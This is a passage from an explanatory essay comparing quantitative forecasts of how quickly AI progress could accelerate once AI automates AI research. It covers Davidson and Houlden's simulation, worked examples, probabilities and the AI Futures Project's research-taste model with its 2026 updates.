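2. The clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
3. The doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(λα(1/r − 1)).
4. r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

As before, λα measures how much extra AI researchers speed up progress, allowing for crowding and the need for experiments. A user has to supply four inputs.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
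|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Records of human research, with adjustments |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning |
| λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about crowding and the importance of labour |

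The initial speed-up is how many times faster software progress would be just after full automation than it was in 2020–2024. One survey asked five researchers how much faster overall AI progress would become. Their answers ranged from two to 20 times and averaged five. If software accounts for half of progress, that average implies a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the implied figure rose to 28.

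Other methods also give high figures. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* accompanies a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. According to Davidson and Houlden, the scenario's team asked AI researchers how having a tenth of the compute would affect their progress. The researchers expected it to be 40% slower, which implies a 21-fold speed-up once AI labour is abundant, given some further assumptions. The standard model gives a 15-fold speed-up, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5.

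Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of eight. Weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easiest improvements before full automation arrives, leaving less for later systems to find.

### How far away the limits are

The distance to the limits has the weakest evidence of the four inputs. Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain, which may use the equivalent of 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Both numbers are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

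They then list ways in which an AI could learn more efficiently than people do.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| The advantages of the ablest people, combined and extended | 3 to 10 times |
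| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The largest potential efficiency gain comes from the Chinchilla rule, under which a network should see about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. By this rule, a smaller network trained on far more data could perform as well with much less computation, though the brain may follow a different rule.

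Together, the gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected some double counting, so they lowered the upper figure to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. They treat each order of magnitude as one year of AI progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

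Even the low end of the estimate is far beyond anything researchers have measured. The 700-fold efficiency gain since GPT-2 is just under three orders of magnitude. But that gain is a reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and there is probably less room for such reductions than for getting better performance from a fixed amount of compute. The historical record is therefore only a rough check on the estimate.

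### Two runs by hand

A worked example shows the effect of each input. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months, or four times a year, and has supplied half of all AI progress. Software alone must therefore double eight times to match one year of overall progress. Suppose the ceiling is ten such years away, or 80 doublings, and λα is 0.3. Automation makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days instead of three months.

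If r starts at 2, the doubling time changes by a factor of 2^(0.3 × (1/2 − 1)), or 0.90, so the second doubling takes 10.3 days. Then r falls by 2/80 to 1.975, and the third doubling takes 9.3 days. If r starts at 0.8, the factor is 1.05. The second doubling takes 12 days and the third 12.7. The next table continues both runs.

| Year's worth of AI progress | r at its start, first run | Time taken | r at its start, second run | Time taken |
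|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 2.2 months | 0.80 | 3.7 months |
| 2nd | 1.8 | 1.0 month | 0.72 | 7.0 months |
| 3rd | 1.6 | 16 days | 0.64 | 18 months |
| 4th | 1.4 | 10 days | 0.56 | 5.5 years |
| 5th | 1.2 | 7 days | 0.48 | Decades |
| 6th | 1.0 | 7 days | | |
| 7th | 0.8 | 10 days | | |
| 8th | 0.6 | 1.1 months | | |
| 9th | 0.4 | 18 months | | |

In the first run, the company makes eight years of progress in less than six months. At the fastest point, when r passes 1, it makes a year of progress in a week. But the ninth year of progress takes 18 months, and the company practically never completes the tenth. The second run slows down from the beginning.

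For the first year's worth of progress, r matters much less than the initial speed-up. That progress takes 2.2 months in one run and 3.7 in the other, while raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 would make either run 16 times as fast. r matters more for later progress because its effect builds up with every doubling. The next table shows how many years of progress happen in the first year after automation.

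| Initial speed-up | r starts at 0.8 | r starts at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 2.1 years | 8.7 years |
| 32 | 3.5 years | 9.2 years |

In the slowest case, raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 8 adds more progress in that first year than raising r from 0.8 to 2. Once the speed-up is 8, r matters far more, because there is time for many more doublings. When both are high, the ceiling is the main constraint, so making automation four times as powerful adds only half a year of progress.

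A large acceleration can also start slowly. With a speed-up of 2 and r starting at 2, the company makes only 1.8 years of progress in the first 12 months, but more than six in its fastest 12 months.

### The probabilities

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. They measured how much progress occurred in the fastest period of each run.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
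|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, going from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and going from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took another three. An explosion would start from AI that already matched top researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that six more years of progress, or a millionfold rise in effective compute, might take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers to 30 million much more capable ones. The original researchers would each think 30 times as fast as a person, and the later ones 120 times as fast.

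This forecast lies between more extreme views. Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that a transition to superintelligence would happen within days or weeks.

Accounting for the time needed to retrain models barely changes the results. Another version starts with present-day AI and lets its contribution grow over five years. It gives a 59% chance of three years of progress in one year, and a 32% chance of ten. Davidson and Houlden think the chance of ten is higher in this version mainly because it uses more favourable values for r and a more distant ceiling.

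They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. This last conclusion follows almost entirely from the range they chose for the ceiling. If software can improve by at most 16 years' worth of progress, no combination of the other inputs can produce 30 years' worth in one year. The simulation therefore shows what a thirtyfold year would require, but it is not independent evidence that such a year is unlikely.

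### How much the guesses matter

Several of the inputs are little better than guesses. Two of the figures for the initial speed-up come from the same five people, who were describing a situation none of them had experienced. Davidson and Houlden base the ceiling partly on the claim that better teaching material could make learning up to 300 times as efficient, but their argument doesn't rule out 3,000. Running a simulation thousands of times can't make up for missing evidence about its inputs, and percentages can make the results look better founded than they are.

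Davidson and Houlden accept much of this. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and describe the distance to the limits as a massive remaining uncertainty. Still, the model is simple enough that anyone can change an assumption and see what follows. For instance, if the limits were much further away, the chance of ten years of progress in one year would rise more than the chance of three years of progress in one.

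The assumption that r declines steadily may matter as much as the ceiling. In the worked example where r starts at its middle value of 1.2, r drops below 1 after less than two years' worth of progress, and the company makes 4.3 years' worth of progress in the first year. If r instead stayed at 1.2 up to the ceiling, all ten years' worth would take about ten months. Davidson and Houlden think r could drop late and suddenly, or fall much sooner if later improvements needed huge experiments.

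The model also leaves out a hard bottleneck in experiments, which would make the explosion smaller, and growth in hardware, which would add to the progress from software.

### A model based on research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the forecasts in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. It follows AI from automated coding to fully automated research and then to superintelligence. The group criticises Davidson and Houlden for converting every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers. It expects an explosion to depend mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

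In the model, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste can still help, because it gets more progress out of each experiment. Progress can therefore accelerate on fixed hardware only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

In the model's middle case, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research take 20% longer than the last. All three forecasts can be compared using the same formula, 2^(1/r − 1).

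| | Davidson and Houlden | AI 2027 | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical value of r | 1.2 | 1.56 to 2.77 | 0.79 |
| Length of each doubling of AI's boost, relative to the last | 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Chance that doublings get shorter | About 60% | Not stated | 38% |
| Hardware | Fixed | Fixed | Growing |

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change from AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It based the new estimate on how fast AI systems have moved through the range of human ability on various measures. Nobody had measured taste directly over a long period, so this input is also uncertain. In 17% of the simulations, the feedback is at least as strong as AI 2027 assumed.

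A low r matters less in this model than in Davidson and Houlden's, because growing hardware keeps improving AI after the software feedback weakens. Very fast and very slow transitions are both less likely than in AI 2027's forecast. With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of its creators, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

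*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added to its model the training runs that AI needs before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast transitions less likely. Lifland also raised the estimate of how quickly taste improves by about a tenth, because of a forthcoming evaluation. Halstead adjusted the results by hand for what the model might be missing. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead set a six-month minimum for the transition, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel.

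The forecasts then changed sharply within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They all now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

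The November forecast mainly predicts when full automation will arrive, but it also bears on how large the acceleration could get afterwards. In the 2025 version of the model, 35% of the simulations with very early automation of coding had stronger feedback than AI 2027's middle case, about twice the share among all simulations. Early automation is therefore some evidence for a larger explosion, at least within the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, doubts this link because companies would have much more hardware if automation came later, and the first AI able to take over research might use it so inefficiently that large efficiency gains would remain.
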